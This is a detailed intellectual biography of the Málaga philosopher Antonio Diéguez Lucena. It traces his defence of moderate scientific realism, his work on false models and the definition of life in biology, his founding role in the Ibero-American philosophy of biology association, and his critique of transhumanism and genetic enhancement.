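# Antonio Diéguez Lucena: from philosophy of science to the critique of transhumanism

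## Education, first posts and the defence of scientific realism, 1984–2010

Antonio Diéguez Lucena is a Spanish philosopher and professor of logic and philosophy of science at the University of Málaga. For much of his career he wrote mainly for other philosophers, often about whether science gives us the truth about things nobody can observe. Since the mid-2010s he has had a much wider readership in Spanish as a critic of transhumanism, the view that we may, or should, use technology to transform the human species.

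Transhumanism goes further than human enhancement, which means using technology to raise human abilities beyond what health requires. A drug that helps a healthy student memorise faster is enhancement, while one that slows dementia is medicine. A person can welcome some enhancement without wanting a new species, and Diéguez's position is close to this. In his *Curriculum Vitae Abreviado* (2025) he calls his position critical, but he grants that biotechnology does good and that using it for enhancement might too. He has also considered what the more extreme proposals would involve. He told Telos (2025), a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, that once a safe technology exists, genetic modification could produce a posthuman species, people so different from us that they could have children only with their own kind. He added that no such technology exists yet.

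Diéguez's earlier work concerns scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. For example, a realist thinks that electrons exist and have roughly the properties physicists ascribe to them, while an anti-realist may use the same physics without believing this.

### Málaga, and a first book on Mill

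Diéguez took his degree in philosophy at Málaga in 1984 and his doctorate there in 1987, winning the university's special prize for each. He began teaching in the same department in 1984 as an assistant, held two further temporary posts, and became a tenured lecturer (*profesor titular*) in 1989. His book on scientific realism, *Realismo científico*, came out in 1998. The *Resolución de 6 de mayo de 2010, de la Universidad de Málaga* (2010), published in Spain's official gazette on 21 May, made him full professor.

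The university published his first book, *La teoría de las ciencias morales en John Stuart Mill*, in 1988. Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, used "moral sciences" to mean the study of human beings and their societies. Esteban Enguita (2014), in *Epistemología y filosofía moral en el pensamiento de John Stuart Mill*, equates Mill's logic of these sciences with what we now call the methodology of the social sciences, and considers it one of the innovations of Mill's *System of Logic*. Mill held that human conduct has causes and follows laws, so its study can be a science in the same sense as astronomy, though a much less exact one. Because investigators can rarely experiment on a society, he proposed collecting regularities from history and then checking whether they follow from the known laws of psychology.

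The book appeared only a year after the doctoral thesis and may well have grown out of it, but this is a guess because the CV does not give the thesis title.

Diéguez was a visiting scholar at Helsinki in 1998 and 2003 and at Harvard in 2007. Helsinki was the university of Ilkka Niiniluoto, one of the two realists he places himself closest to. Harvard had long been the university of Hilary Putnam, who gave the best-known argument for realism and later raised one of the main challenges to it.

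### The argument from success and its critics

Putnam's argument starts from the predictive success of mature scientific theories, which sometimes predict things that nobody has yet seen. We should expect this success if the theories are roughly true, but it would be an enormous coincidence if they were badly wrong about what the world contains. In Putnam's phrase, realism is the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle. The conclusion that the theories are probably roughly true is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms.

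The history of light shows both why the argument for realism is persuasive and why it is open to doubt. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted to the French Academy of Sciences a theory of light as waves, which he took to travel through an invisible medium, the ether. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges and an opponent of the wave theory, showed that it had a seemingly absurd implication, that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. A realist in 1819 had strong reason to believe in the ether. But in 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea after Einstein's work of 1905.

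In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan turned such cases into a general objection. He listed many successful theories whose central terms turned out to refer to nothing, among them phlogiston (the supposed substance of fire), caloric (the supposed fluid of heat) and several kinds of ether. If so many successful theories of the past were false, we have grounds to expect that ours are false too. Laudan also argued that a theory can refer to real things and still fail. Eighteenth-century chemists who spoke of atoms were speaking of something real, but their atomic theory had little success.

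In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen avoided the realist's conclusion by arguing that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. On this view, accepting Fresnel's theory means trusting it about spots and shadows and suspending judgement on the ether. The success of science also needs no miracle, because scientists discard the theories that fail and keep the ones that succeed. This selection explains why the theories we have are successful, but it does not explain why Fresnel's theory in particular was right about a spot that nobody had looked for.

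In *Realismo científico* Diéguez replied that Laudan attributes to realists three assumptions they do not need: that a theory whose terms refer to nothing can never succeed, that a theory whose terms do refer always succeeds, and that success justifies calling a theory true. Realists, he argued, claim only that reference to real things explains why theories succeed, when they do. He returned to the subject in his 2006 paper "Why Does Laudan's Confutation of Convergent Realism Fail?".

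The weaker claim can still explain success, although a follower of Laudan may ask what reference contributes if it sometimes occurs without success and success sometimes occurs without it. Smoking explains many lung cancers, even though most smokers never develop one and some non-smokers do. But the weaker claim is harder to support than the claim about smoking, because we have cancer rates for smokers and non-smokers and no comparable count of true and false theories. Although Laudan's list is a selection of striking cases rather than a count, it is enough to put the burden of proof on the realist.

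Later realists have tried to lighten this burden with a strategy that Vickers (2013) describes in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*. They look for the components of a false theory that produced its success and try to show that those were at least approximately true. The prospects look good for Fresnel's theory, because the bright spot follows from the way waves add up and cancel. That part survives in the modern theory of light, whereas the ether played little role in the calculation. The difficulty is that we rely on what we now believe to separate the parts that produced the success from those that didn't, so Vickers also considers a method for identifying some of them in advance.

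### A world with some structure of its own

Diéguez describes his view as a moderate realism, close to those of Niiniluoto and Philip Kitcher. He takes from Niiniluoto the idea that theories can be nearer to the truth or further from it, so that science can progress through a series of theories none of which is exactly right. Someone who thinks the solar system has nine planets is wrong, but less wrong than someone who thinks it has fifty. Karl Popper tried to make this idea precise. He proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all of the other's true consequences and no additional false ones, and also has either additional true consequences or fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller each proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Niiniluoto instead measures how far the possibilities a theory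 leaves open are from the actual one.

Diéguez takes the comparison of theories with maps from Kitcher. A road map and a weather map of Spain show different things and use different conventions. No map could be complete, but one that shows the Guadalquivir flowing into the Bay of Biscay is false.

In *La relatividad conceptual y el problema de la verdad* (2007), Diéguez argues that Niiniluoto and Kitcher both need to explain more. His target is Putnam's later thesis of conceptual relativity, which holds that the world does not come already divided into objects. On this view, we can describe gravity as bodies acting on each other at a distance or as the action of a field between them, and nothing in the world makes one description the only correct one. The question "How many objects are there?" has an answer only after we have chosen a set of concepts. Niiniluoto and Kitcher accept much of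 this but keep the correspondence theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it agrees with how things are.

Diéguez asks what a true statement would then correspond to. A world with no structure would contain nothing for a statement to match. But if our concepts have already arranged the world, we seem to be comparing some of our ideas with others, and what we call correspondence is only coherence. Appealing to our causal contact with the world does not solve this problem. Such contact might show which statements work in practice, but correspondence is not itself a causal relation, since a statement about a future event can be true now, before the event has had any effect on us.

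Niiniluoto answered by distinguishing facts as they stand in the world, not yet identified by any language, from the same facts once we have described them. Diéguez thinks this distinction concedes that the world has a structure of its own, because the unidentified facts fit some descriptions and not others. Niiniluoto himself allows the world a basic structure of space, time and causes. Diéguez makes the same point with Kitcher's maps. There are many possible maps of the London Underground, but all the useful ones have a similar structure, and none of them can be used to navigate Paris.

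He then sets out three positions. The one he calls Platonic-Aristotelian holds that the world comes fully sorted into categories, so that exactly one description of it is correct and complete. The Kantian position holds that the world has no structure except what our concepts give it. His own intermediate position, moderate ontological realism, holds that the world has a basic structure that permits many descriptions, perhaps infinitely many, but excludes others. Intelligent beings with quite different minds might have a chemistry unlike ours, but they too would find that what we call oil does not dissolve in what we call water. He borrows an image from Umberto Eco, in which butchers in different countries cut up an ox differently, but none has a cut that includes both the muzzle and the tail.

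The case against the Kantian position is that it cannot support truth as correspondence or explain why the world resists some of our classifications. It also makes evolution puzzling, because if all structure came from the mind, the environment would have no part in explaining why our mental abilities help us survive in it.

The first of these will persuade only people who already want correspondence. Putnam did not, at least for some decades, and Diéguez concedes that this was consistent. The second is the strongest, and it is hard to see how a thoroughgoing Kantian could answer it, but it establishes only a minimal structure. Diéguez also notes that Putnam at times comes close to the moderate view, so the two may disagree less than their labels suggest. None of this answers van Fraassen, who can agree that the world has a structure and still doubt that we know its unobservable part. The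 2007 argument explains what it would be for a theory to be true, but Diéguez still needs the argument from success to give reasons to think that our theories *are* true.

The ether fits this position, though Diéguez does not use it as an example there. On a moderate realist view, Fresnel was wrong about what fills space but right about a pattern in the behaviour of light that any later theory has to account for, whatever objects it puts in the ether's place. The position still has followers. In a thesis written in Mexico, Jiménez González (2025) draws on Diéguez, Putnam and Niiniluoto to develop what he calls a dimensional scientific realism.

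### From realism to naturalism

In his CV Diéguez says that his work on realism gradually turned into an analysis and defence of naturalism, the view that philosophy should be continuous with the sciences and use their results. This change is visible in the 2007 paper, where he uses scientific findings to argue about metaphysics and so does not treat metaphysics as something to be settled before science can begin. He cites experiments in which people could not perceive a visual stimulus that lacked all structure, and takes them as evidence that the structure comes partly from outside the mind. He also argues against the Platonic-Aristotelian view by citing findings from cognitive science that the mind is active and inventive in forming categories.

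He had already seen that scientific results do not always help the realist. In *Realismo y epistemología evolucionista de los mecanismos cognitivos*, Diéguez (2002) examined the attempt to support realism from evolution and judged the existing arguments too weak. Even if our mental abilities exist because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, it does not follow that they helped by delivering truths. An animal that bolts at every rustle in the grass is usually wrong about the predator, but it survives. This view is consistent with the evolutionary argument he used five years later, which requires only the premise that the world contributes something to the success of our abilities. That premise is compatible with a good deal of error.

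Some naturalists have wanted realism to be a scientific hypothesis. Laudan treated it as one and held that history had refuted it. *El contenido empírico del realismo científico*, an article in the Málaga journal *Contrastes*, gives a reason to doubt that realism can be tested at all. If a theory is true, we should already expect it to keep succeeding, so its success is not separate evidence for realism. If that is right, naturalists can still use science to argue for realism, but they should not expect an experiment to decide the matter. Diéguez's interest in what science could contribute then led him to biology, where he asked whether arguments developed for physics also hold.

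### Whether technology runs its own course

At the same time he worked on the philosophy of technology, particularly technological determinism, the thesis that technology follows its own course and shapes society. It is possible to hold one part of this thesis without the other. In *Algunas precisiones sobre el determinismo tecnológico y la tecnología autónoma*, Parente distinguishes determinism from the idea of autonomous technology, and argues that the American theorist Langdon Winner stressed the autonomy of technology without being a determinist.

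Diéguez's main early text on this subject is *Milenarismo tecnológico* (2001), which examines predictions that intelligent robots would replace humanity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued in the 1980s that giving up the research would not save us. If the United States stopped alone, it would lose to the Soviet Union militarily or to its trading partners economically. If all of humanity stopped, it would still die out because it had renounced progress. Diéguez granted for the sake of argument that machines cleverer than us would come, but denied that they would necessarily replace us. Robots would drive us to extinction only if they could maintain and reproduce themselves, wanted to do so, could manage without us, and needed largely the same resources as we do, and he argued that intelligence does not guarantee any of these conditions.

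Diéguez objected to inferring "this will happen to us" from "this can be built". People still have to decide which machines to build and how much control to give them, and he complained that artificial intelligence had no ethics of technology comparable to bioethics. He also argued that narrowly specialised robots were more likely because the market would find them more profitable, but that claim looks weak now that companies have invested enormous sums in general-purpose systems. Moravec's point about rivalry is also stronger than Diéguez's talk of millenarian fantasy allows. Each country or company may be free to stop but still have good reason to continue if it expects the others to. People can sometimes solve such coordination problems by agreement, so rivalry does not show that technology has a will of its own.

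Rosales Rodríguez (2002), in *El determinismo tecnológico y la "dialéctica de la historia"*, argued that many philosophers of technology had rejected technological determinism hastily and unfairly. The paper draws on the German thinkers Hans Freyer and Friedrich Rapp to argue that determinism captures something real about how history unfolds.

Diéguez thinks the possibility of choice also brings responsibility. Here he again follows Kitcher, who holds that science looks for truths that matter to people for some purpose, and that human needs, especially those of the worst off, should help set its agenda. In *Ciencia, tecnología y tecnociencia socialmente responsables* (2024), Diéguez applies this to researchers who would rather leave the consequences of their work to engineers. He asks whether a mathematician acts responsibly in improving facial recognition algorithms, knowing that authoritarian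 governments use them to control their populations. He maintains that the mathematician cannot leave this question to someone else, though he does not claim it has an easy answer.

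## Philosophy of biology and the Ibero-American association, to 2015

In his CV, Diéguez Lucena lists 139 credits from the biology degree at Málaga, taken over three years of the course, and says that two lines of research began with them. In one, he asked whether the arguments for and against scientific realism, which philosophers had nearly always applied to physics, have any force in biology. In the other, he asked whether evolution supports realism and how cognitive abilities evolved in animals. He published two books in this period, *La evolución del conocimiento* (2011), on the evolution of the mind, and *La vida bajo escrutinio* (2012), an introduction to the philosophy of biology.

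Biology is a hard case for a realist. Physicists often explain events by citing a law, such as the law of gravitation, and the realist can say that the law is roughly true. Biologists have few such laws, perhaps none, and regularly use models they know to be false to explain things. If false models can succeed, success is less obviously a sign of truth.

### Survival and truth

Evolution seems at first to support realism. Monkeys that misjudged the distance to the next branch fell, so those that judged it well left more descendants. By the same reasoning, natural selection should have given us mostly reliable senses and habits of thought.

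The standard objection, which Diéguez had accepted in 2002, is that selection favors survival, not truth. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned this into an argument against naturalism in the 1990s. He argued that if unguided evolution produced our minds, we have no good reason to trust the beliefs they form, including our belief in the theory of evolution.

In 2007 Diéguez made the narrower claim that the world contributes something to the success of our abilities, and this claim can withstand the objection about survival. An animal that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about the danger, but its caution is useful only because some rustles come from predators.

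That is enough for his moderate realism about the structure of the world. It gives no reason to believe in electrons, because our ancestors didn't need to know about them to survive. We depend on instruments and experiments for that belief, and Plantinga can answer that we read the instruments with the same evolved minds. The naturalist has to accept some circularity here, as does everyone else, because any check on our reasoning has to use reasoning.

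### Explaining with false models

In *La función explicativa de los modelos en biología*, Diéguez (2013) rejects the common view that explaining an event means deriving it from a scientific law. He argues that biology has few laws, so on this view it would explain hardly anything. He instead counts as an explanation any answer to a scientific question that improves our understanding of a phenomenon, even if the question does not begin with "why". For example, the model of the cell membrane as a double layer of fatty molecules explains how the membrane could plausibly let some substances through and keep others out.

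An obvious worry is that understanding may be only a feeling, which astrologers have too. Diéguez proposed some tests for real understanding in his paper for *I Congreso de la Asociación Iberoamericana de Filosofía de la Biología* (Diéguez, Claramonte and colleagues, 2012), and published an article on the question in *History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences* the following year. A model meant to represent something real fails if, for example, it leaves out a factor on which the system depends, its mechanisms have no counterpart in the system, or its further predictions keep failing. These tests are sensible, but applying several of them requires already knowing a good deal about the real mechanism. They are more useful for explaining why we were right to discard an old model than for deciding whether to trust a new one.

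Diéguez (2017), in *Modelos falsos en la ciencia*, sorts false models by the work that their falsehood does. Some are first approximations that scientists can correct. His example is Vito Volterra's model of predators and prey, in which P is the density of prey and D the density of predators:

dP/dt = rP − aPD

dD/dt = haPD − mD

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a is the rate at which each predator catches them, h is the efficiency with which predators turn food into offspring, and m is the rate at which predators die or leave. Without predators, the prey would multiply for ever, which is absurd. Replacing rP with rP(1 − P/K), where K is the largest number of prey the environment can support, corrects this. It also makes the swings in the two populations die down or disappear, instead of continuing endlessly as they do in the original model.

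Correcting the Hardy–Weinberg model in this way would be pointless, because the model is useful for detecting how real populations depart from it. It describes an infinite population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. If a gene has two variants with frequencies p and q, the three possible combinations will have frequencies p², 2pq and q². With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, 48% of individuals should carry one copy of each variant. If a biologist finds only 30%, something that the model leaves out, perhaps inbreeding, must be causing the difference.

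Other models describe things that nobody thinks exist. Laurence Hurst modelled a population of single-celled organisms with three mating types and found that they should evolve towards having two unless finding a mate is very difficult. Diéguez calls such models contrastive and thinks this one helps explain why most species have only two sexes.

Diéguez concludes that understanding, unlike knowledge, does not require that most of the beliefs involved be true. The American philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees, pointing out that we can understand the theory of phlogiston without thereby understanding combustion. Kvanvig's supporters also have a good reply to the example of the three mating types. We learn from Hurst that such a population *would* be unstable in most conditions, which is true even though the population is imaginary. Much the same applies to the Volterra and Hardy–Weinberg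 models, since biologists know where they are false and reason accordingly. Diéguez is right that the falsehoods are indispensable, but they seem to help because people combine them with true beliefs.

If so, these models are no great threat to realism. Cases in which scientists did not know that their model was false are harder, and Diéguez returns to the ether to discuss them. He holds that a model of something non-existent gives us understanding only if it helped to develop laws or hypotheses that today's theories support. James Clerk Maxwell's model of the ether passes this test, because it led him to conclude that light is an electromagnetic wave, while Ptolemy's epicycles fail. But a physicist in 1870 could not have applied the test, because it depends on what we now believe. Realist attempts to find the true parts of old theories have the same weakness.

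### What a virus and a synthetic cell have in common

In 1976 two Viking spacecraft landed on Mars and tested the soil for life. Their three experiments looked for signs of metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism gets energy and maintains its body. They detected gases that organisms could have given off, but the soil's unusual chemistry could also have produced them. Diéguez (2008), in *¿Es la vida un género natural?*, points out that a practical test for life is not yet a definition of it. Radu Popa had collected almost a hundred definitions by 2004.

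Short definitions of life include or exclude the wrong things. If living things are those that copy themselves and evolve, DNA molecules and some computer programs may count as alive, while a mule does not. If living things are those that exchange matter and energy with their surroundings to remain stable, a whirlpool is alive. Requiring enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in our cells, would exclude the whirlpool, but it would also rule out in advance any life on other planets that lacks enzymes.

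Diéguez disagrees with those who conclude that "life" is a matter of convention. If it were, he argues, scientists could settle whether a Martian sample was alive by taking a vote, and we could learn nothing about life itself from finding it elsewhere. He prefers an idea that the American philosopher Richard Boyd had applied to species. Essentialists think a kind must have properties that all and only its members possess, whereas Boyd requires only a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms make each more likely when the others are present. He calls such clusters homeostatic, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Diéguez applied the idea to life in 2008 and again, in English, in "Life as a homeostatic property cluster" (*Biological Theory*, 2013).

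In a bacterium, for example, metabolism supplies the energy and materials for copying DNA, the DNA specifies the enzymes that run the metabolism, and the membrane keeps everything in one place. No single property is required. A mule cannot reproduce and a dormant seed may have no detectable metabolism, but both count as alive because they have enough of the other properties.

A virus has genes, reproduces and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and uses that of the cell it infects. Diéguez treats viruses as doubtful cases, to be settled by what we learn about them rather than by the meaning of a word, and accepts that some cases may never be settled. He did not expect doubtful cases to multiply, and observed that nobody had found anything intermediate between viruses and bacteria. That was already open to question in 2008, because in 2003 biologists had described the mimivirus, which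 is larger than some bacteria and has genes for part of the machinery that makes proteins.

Some synthetic cells count as living and others do not. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States built the genome of one bacterium from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. On the cluster account this cell is plainly alive, because it has all the usual properties of life and its own processes maintain them. It does not matter that the genome was made in a laboratory.

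Suppose that someone trying to build a cell from scratch encloses DNA and enzymes in a fatty membrane, and the resulting bubble makes proteins for a few hours but cannot replace its enzymes or divide. It has several of the properties on the list, but the experimenter is keeping them together. The cluster account would place it nearer to life than the same chemicals in a test tube, and nearer still if it could renew its own parts. Research has moved in a similar direction. *Defining life as a non-essentialist natural kind* (Soler Parra, 2019) recounts that the Italian chemist Pier Luigi Luisi first defined living things strictly as systems that produce themselves, and later came to regard minimal cells as large families of possibilities.

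Diéguez himself raises the objection that a single dog is also a cluster of properties that mechanisms hold together, so the account seems to make each individual a natural kind. He considers this problem minor compared with those of the rival views. A more serious objection, which Carl Craver made to Boyd and Soler Parra brings against Diéguez, is that scientists can study the same process through different mechanisms, and which one they treat as important depends on their interests.

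Viruses illustrate this. A biochemist who examines a virus particle alone finds no mechanism maintaining its properties, but a virologist who follows the whole infection does, because the viral genes make the host produce new particles, which carry the genes to other cells. Whether a virus belongs to the cluster thus depends partly on how much of the process we include. Diéguez could answer that both mechanisms are real and that his realism has always allowed several correct descriptions of one world. That seems a fair answer, but it means that the boundary is partly a matter of convention.

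Amilburu Martínez and Soler Parra (2021), in *Géneros naturales y definición de vida*, credit Diéguez with allowing for vague boundaries and for different definitions in different sciences. They would also drop the opposition between natural and conventional kinds, which in their view makes it harder to ask what a definition is for. By contrast, Alvarado (2023) argues in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?* that a definition of life's essence may still be possible. The question of whether life has an essence also bears on Diéguez's later work, in which he rejects the idea of a fixed human nature.

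### The association and the journals

Philosophers of biology who wrote in Spanish or Portuguese had met before, but they had no common organisation until they founded AIFIBI at the end of a congress in Valencia on 28–30 November 2012. Diéguez was one of the nine organisers, along with Gustavo Caponi from Brazil and Arantza Etxeberria from the Basque Country. The programme had eight sections, on subjects from the origin of life to biology and society, and eight symposia. Diéguez spoke on models and took part in a session in memory of the Spanish philosopher of biology Carlos Castrodeza.

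According to Casanueva, López Beltrán and Martínez (2017), in *Filosofía de la biología en Iberoamérica*, the association drew on existing groups, most notably in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Argentina. It aims to support research, teaching and public communication, and it includes people who study the history of the life sciences or their place in society. It holds a congress every three years.

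Diéguez was the association's first elected president and served until September 2015, the month of its second congress, in Valle de Bravo, Mexico. Before the congress, ten academics, most of them at Mexican institutions, issued a call in the association's name, *Hacia una agenda social de la filosofía de la biología* (AIFIBI, 2015). They invited philosophers of biology to act on social problems as well as analyse them, and named genetically modified organisms, racism, the commercialisation of health care and the damage done by extractive industries. Diéguez did not sign the call, so it is better evidence of what some members wanted than of his own priorities. The association continued after its founders left office, and AIFIBI's *Segunda circular* (2024) announced a fifth congress for August 2025 in Buenos Aires.

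He also edited *Contrastes*, the Málaga philosophy journal, from 2013 to 2024, and *Theoria*, a philosophy of science journal published by the University of the Basque Country, from November 2015 to January 2019. In 2013 *Contrastes* published a collection he had coordinated on current philosophy of biology. A second collection, on animal and human nature, appeared as a book in 2014.

He did some of his work in these years with scientists. From 2012 to 2016 he belonged to a project on the large fossil mammals of Orce, in the province of Granada, led by the palaeontologist Paul Palmqvist. He was also a visiting professor at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), and from 2013 to 2015 he took part in its project on bioartefacts, living things that people have altered or designed for a purpose, such as bacteria engineered to make insulin. The philosopher Jorge Enrique Linares Salgado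 led the project with Elena Arriaga Arellano of the university's biotechnology institute, on a budget of 750,000 pesos. They set out to study the philosophical problems such organisms raise and their social and environmental consequences.

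## From synthetic biology to the critique of human enhancement, 2013–2024

While working on engineered organisms with the bioartefacts group in Mexico, Diéguez was already asking what the same techniques might do to people. Synthetic biologists use engineering methods to design and build living systems or parts of them. Most worked on microbes, fuels and medicines, but in *Biología sintética, transhumanismo y ciencia bien ordenada*, Diéguez (2013) predicted that in the very long run they would want to redesign the human genome. Genetic engineers could already move genes from one species to another, but synthetic biology raised the prospect of genes that had never existed, perhaps built from chemical units that no organism uses.

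George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and the science writer Ed Regis had played this down by pointing out that every couple who have a child create new strings of DNA. Diéguez replied that a laboratory might produce in hours a working gene that nature would take tens of thousands of years to reach, if it ever did. He wanted representative citizens, advised by experts, to set the aims of research, an arrangement that Kitcher calls well-ordered science, and he did not propose a ban. He also suggested asking transhumanists how much their proposals would help the worst-off, especially in the poorest countries.

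From April to June 2015 he was a visitor at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, then led by Julian Savulescu, one of the best-known defenders of enhancement. In the Centre's *Video Interview* he spoke about his research on the philosophy of biology and technology. He also called on Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who worked in the same building, and left him ten written questions. *Contrastes* published the answers five years later as *Looking to the future of technology and human being* (Sandberg and Diéguez, 2020), which covers most of the objections that Diéguez has pressed since.

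By 2016 Diéguez had moved from synthetic biology to human enhancement. *La biología sintética y el imperativo de mejoramiento* (Diéguez, 2016) starts with synthetic biology but soon turns to twelve common arguments for enhancing people and his own reasons for caution. Herder published his books *Transhumanismo* in 2017 and *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate Bodies") in 2021. A review in a Colombian journal, *Transhumanismo tecnocientífico, ¿un nuevo metarrelato?* (2023), credits the first with great influence on Spanish-speaking readers and describes the second as a sequel with more proposals and less exposition. Diéguez became a full member of the Málaga Academy of Sciences in April 2019.

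### Human nature and dignity

Many opponents of enhancement appeal to human nature. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks our dignity depends on a nature that biotechnology could damage. Diéguez thinks this is the wrong basis for opposing enhancement. Our species has changed and will go on changing, and biology gives little support to an essentialist definition of it. People have also appealed to a natural order to defend the subjection of women and of supposedly inferior races. And the argument cannot persuade transhumanists, because it assumes what they deny.

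Sandberg put a dilemma to him. A narrow definition of the human essence risks repeating old prejudices about who counts as fully human, but posthumans would probably meet a broad one, such as the ability to act morally.

Other philosophers writing in Spanish still appeal to human nature in this debate. Marcos (2019), who recommends Diéguez's first book on the subject as an introduction, complains that transhumanists see our limits only as constraints and never as part of what makes us who we are. Postigo Solana (2022), in *Naturaleza humana y transhumanismo*, counts finitude and vulnerability among the traits common to all human beings, along with freedom and dignity. Rodríguez Comellas, in *La patologización de la condición humana*, criticises transhumanists for treating human nature as a deficiency that technology should correct. The objection from evolution is weaker against these views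 than against Fukuyama's, since all of us may be finite and vulnerable now, whatever our descendants are like. But these views still need to explain why we should keep a trait merely because we share it, since people everywhere were once vulnerable to smallpox and few regret its eradication.

Diéguez treats dignity in much the same way. In 2020 he published an article on the appeal to dignity in *Cuadernos Hispanoamericanos* and summarised his view in another, *La función ideológica del transhumanismo y algunos de sus presupuestos* (Diéguez, 2020). The second article begins with UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome, which bases the recognition of our dignity on the genome. On that reading, editing the genome puts dignity at risk. He finds this odd because we usually think dignity does not depend on biology, and he considers the concept too vague to settle hard cases. His main point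 is that editing genes to cure a disease, or to make someone more resistant to it, can promote a person's dignity, provided it leaves them better able to run their own life and does not turn them into an instrument. He cites the German Ethics Council, which had argued that if the technique were safe, refusing to use it could sometimes offend against an individual's dignity.

López Frías (2014), in *Dignidad y bioética*, defends the opposite view, that dignity is a key term in this debate. Morales Aguilera (2025), in *La dignidad humana frente al transhumanismo*, also gives human dignity a central place and rejects the idea of a posthuman dignity. Diéguez may be closer to them than he sounds, because he keeps the rule against treating people as mere instruments, which is what many philosophers since Kant have meant by dignity. He drops the claim that this rule depends on our genes.

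### Neither a ban nor a supermarket

Even if nothing in human nature forbids enhancement, Diéguez does not think parents should be free to choose whatever they like for their children. He rejects such a market, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick called a genetic supermarket, as firmly as he rejects a total ban, and most of his 2016 article explains why.

Its defenders tend to assume that people will agree on which traits are better. Diéguez cites a well-known case in which two deaf women chose a sperm donor who was likely to give them a deaf child, because they regarded deafness as a cultural identity worth passing on. Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best prospects seems to condemn the women's choice, but he also believes in parental freedom and decided that it should prevail. He would intervene only if such choices became common, which he thought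 unlikely.

Even traits that everyone wants may conflict. The brain already uses about a fifth of the calories we eat, and a more powerful one might need more. If everybody lived indefinitely, hardly anybody could have children. Better individuals don't necessarily make a better society either, since brilliant people may lack suitable work and some may be criminals.

Choosing traits is also much harder biologically than the image of a supermarket suggests. One gene usually affects several traits, and thousands of genes may contribute to intelligence, all of them interacting with the environment. Diéguez borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's example of a gene that may be associated with ten extra IQ points but also with a 10% chance of torsion dystonia, a disease whose muscle spasms can put a person in a wheelchair. He therefore thinks that raising intelligence by genetic engineering is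 unrealistic for the foreseeable future. In *Edición genética en humanos y la necesaria pregunta por los fines*, he describes the use of gene editing to cure diseases as hopeful and its use for enhancement as more questionable.

Sandberg defends a position close to the supermarket. He believes in a right to "morphological freedom", which means we may change our bodies and minds, or leave them alone, as long as we understand what we are doing and do not harm the freedom of others. He thinks a change should be prohibited only if it does active harm, not just because other people dislike it, and he remarked that in a world that allows cars "that is a high threshold". But this is a right over one's own body, and Sandberg himself thinks the hard cases concern children, because somebody else has to decide for them.

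Diéguez also asked him whether this was eugenics under another name. Sandberg answered that the new kind avoids the faults of the old, because the state forces nobody, there is no single ideal of genetic perfection, and parents choose for many different reasons. Diéguez doubts that coercion was the only thing wrong with the old eugenics. Like Kitcher, he fears that free choices may push a whole population toward whatever its society values. Evidence for this comes from parts of China and India, where so many parents used prenatal scans to avoid having daughters, often illegally, that the proportion of boys among newborns rose sharply.

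Diéguez takes a position between the two extremes and wants to judge enhancements case by case. Influential advisory bodies have taken a similar line. In 2017 the US National Academies accepted that trials of heritable gene editing might one day be permissible, but only to treat or prevent disease and under strict conditions. A year later Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics did not rule out enhancement, provided it served the welfare of the future person and was consistent with social justice. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, condemnation was almost unanimous. Diéguez notes that the critics objected less to enhancement itself than to the haste and lack of safety.

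### What an enhancement is for

Judging case by case requires some standard. In *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, the journalist Eva Catalán asked Diéguez how we could decide which enhancements to accept without first knowing what makes us human. He answered that we need clear, agreed criteria for what we regard as properly human and what we would like to change, but that these need not and cannot be permanent, because we do not know what moral ideals future generations will have.

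That explains how a society might decide, but not what would make its decision right. A society could agree, for example, to make its children more obedient. The criteria are also easier to revise than people who have already been altered. If we changed our minds in 2080 about an edit common in 2050, millions might already carry it. And some enhancements could alter the judgement of those who do the revising. People designed to be content with their design, for instance, would presumably approve of it. In the 2016 article Diéguez quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who suggests that when we can manipulate our desires, the real question will be what we want to want.

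Besides agreement, Diéguez's writings appeal repeatedly to personal autonomy, the interests of the worst-off, and democratic equality, none of which depends on a fixed human nature. These standards count against engineering people to be obedient, even if that were popular, and in favour of engineering resistance to malaria. They help less with the case of the deaf couple, where people disagree about what a good life requires.

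He also distinguishes between strengthening abilities that people already have and adding new ones, such as breathing under water. He thinks we should examine new abilities more closely, especially if they would prevent enhanced people from having children with everyone else, or break the continuity of a person's identity so abruptly that it amounted to that person's death. He does not say that such changes are always bad, and the loss of one's identity would be a reason for concern in any species. Both points are a reply to a possible objection, that the distinction brings human nature back as a standard.

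For a deeper answer he turns to José Ortega y Gasset, the Spanish philosopher who lectured on technology in 1933. In his CV Diéguez Lucena describes Ortega's philosophy as a possible starting point for criticising transhumanism. Ortega may seem an odd ally, because he held that human beings have no nature, only a history. Other animals adapt to their surroundings, but we use technology to adapt our surroundings to ourselves. We do this not only to survive but also to have things like music and books, which are biologically superfluous but without which we would not regard our lives as human. Each of us has to invent a life, as a novelist invents a character, and technology gives us the means to live it.

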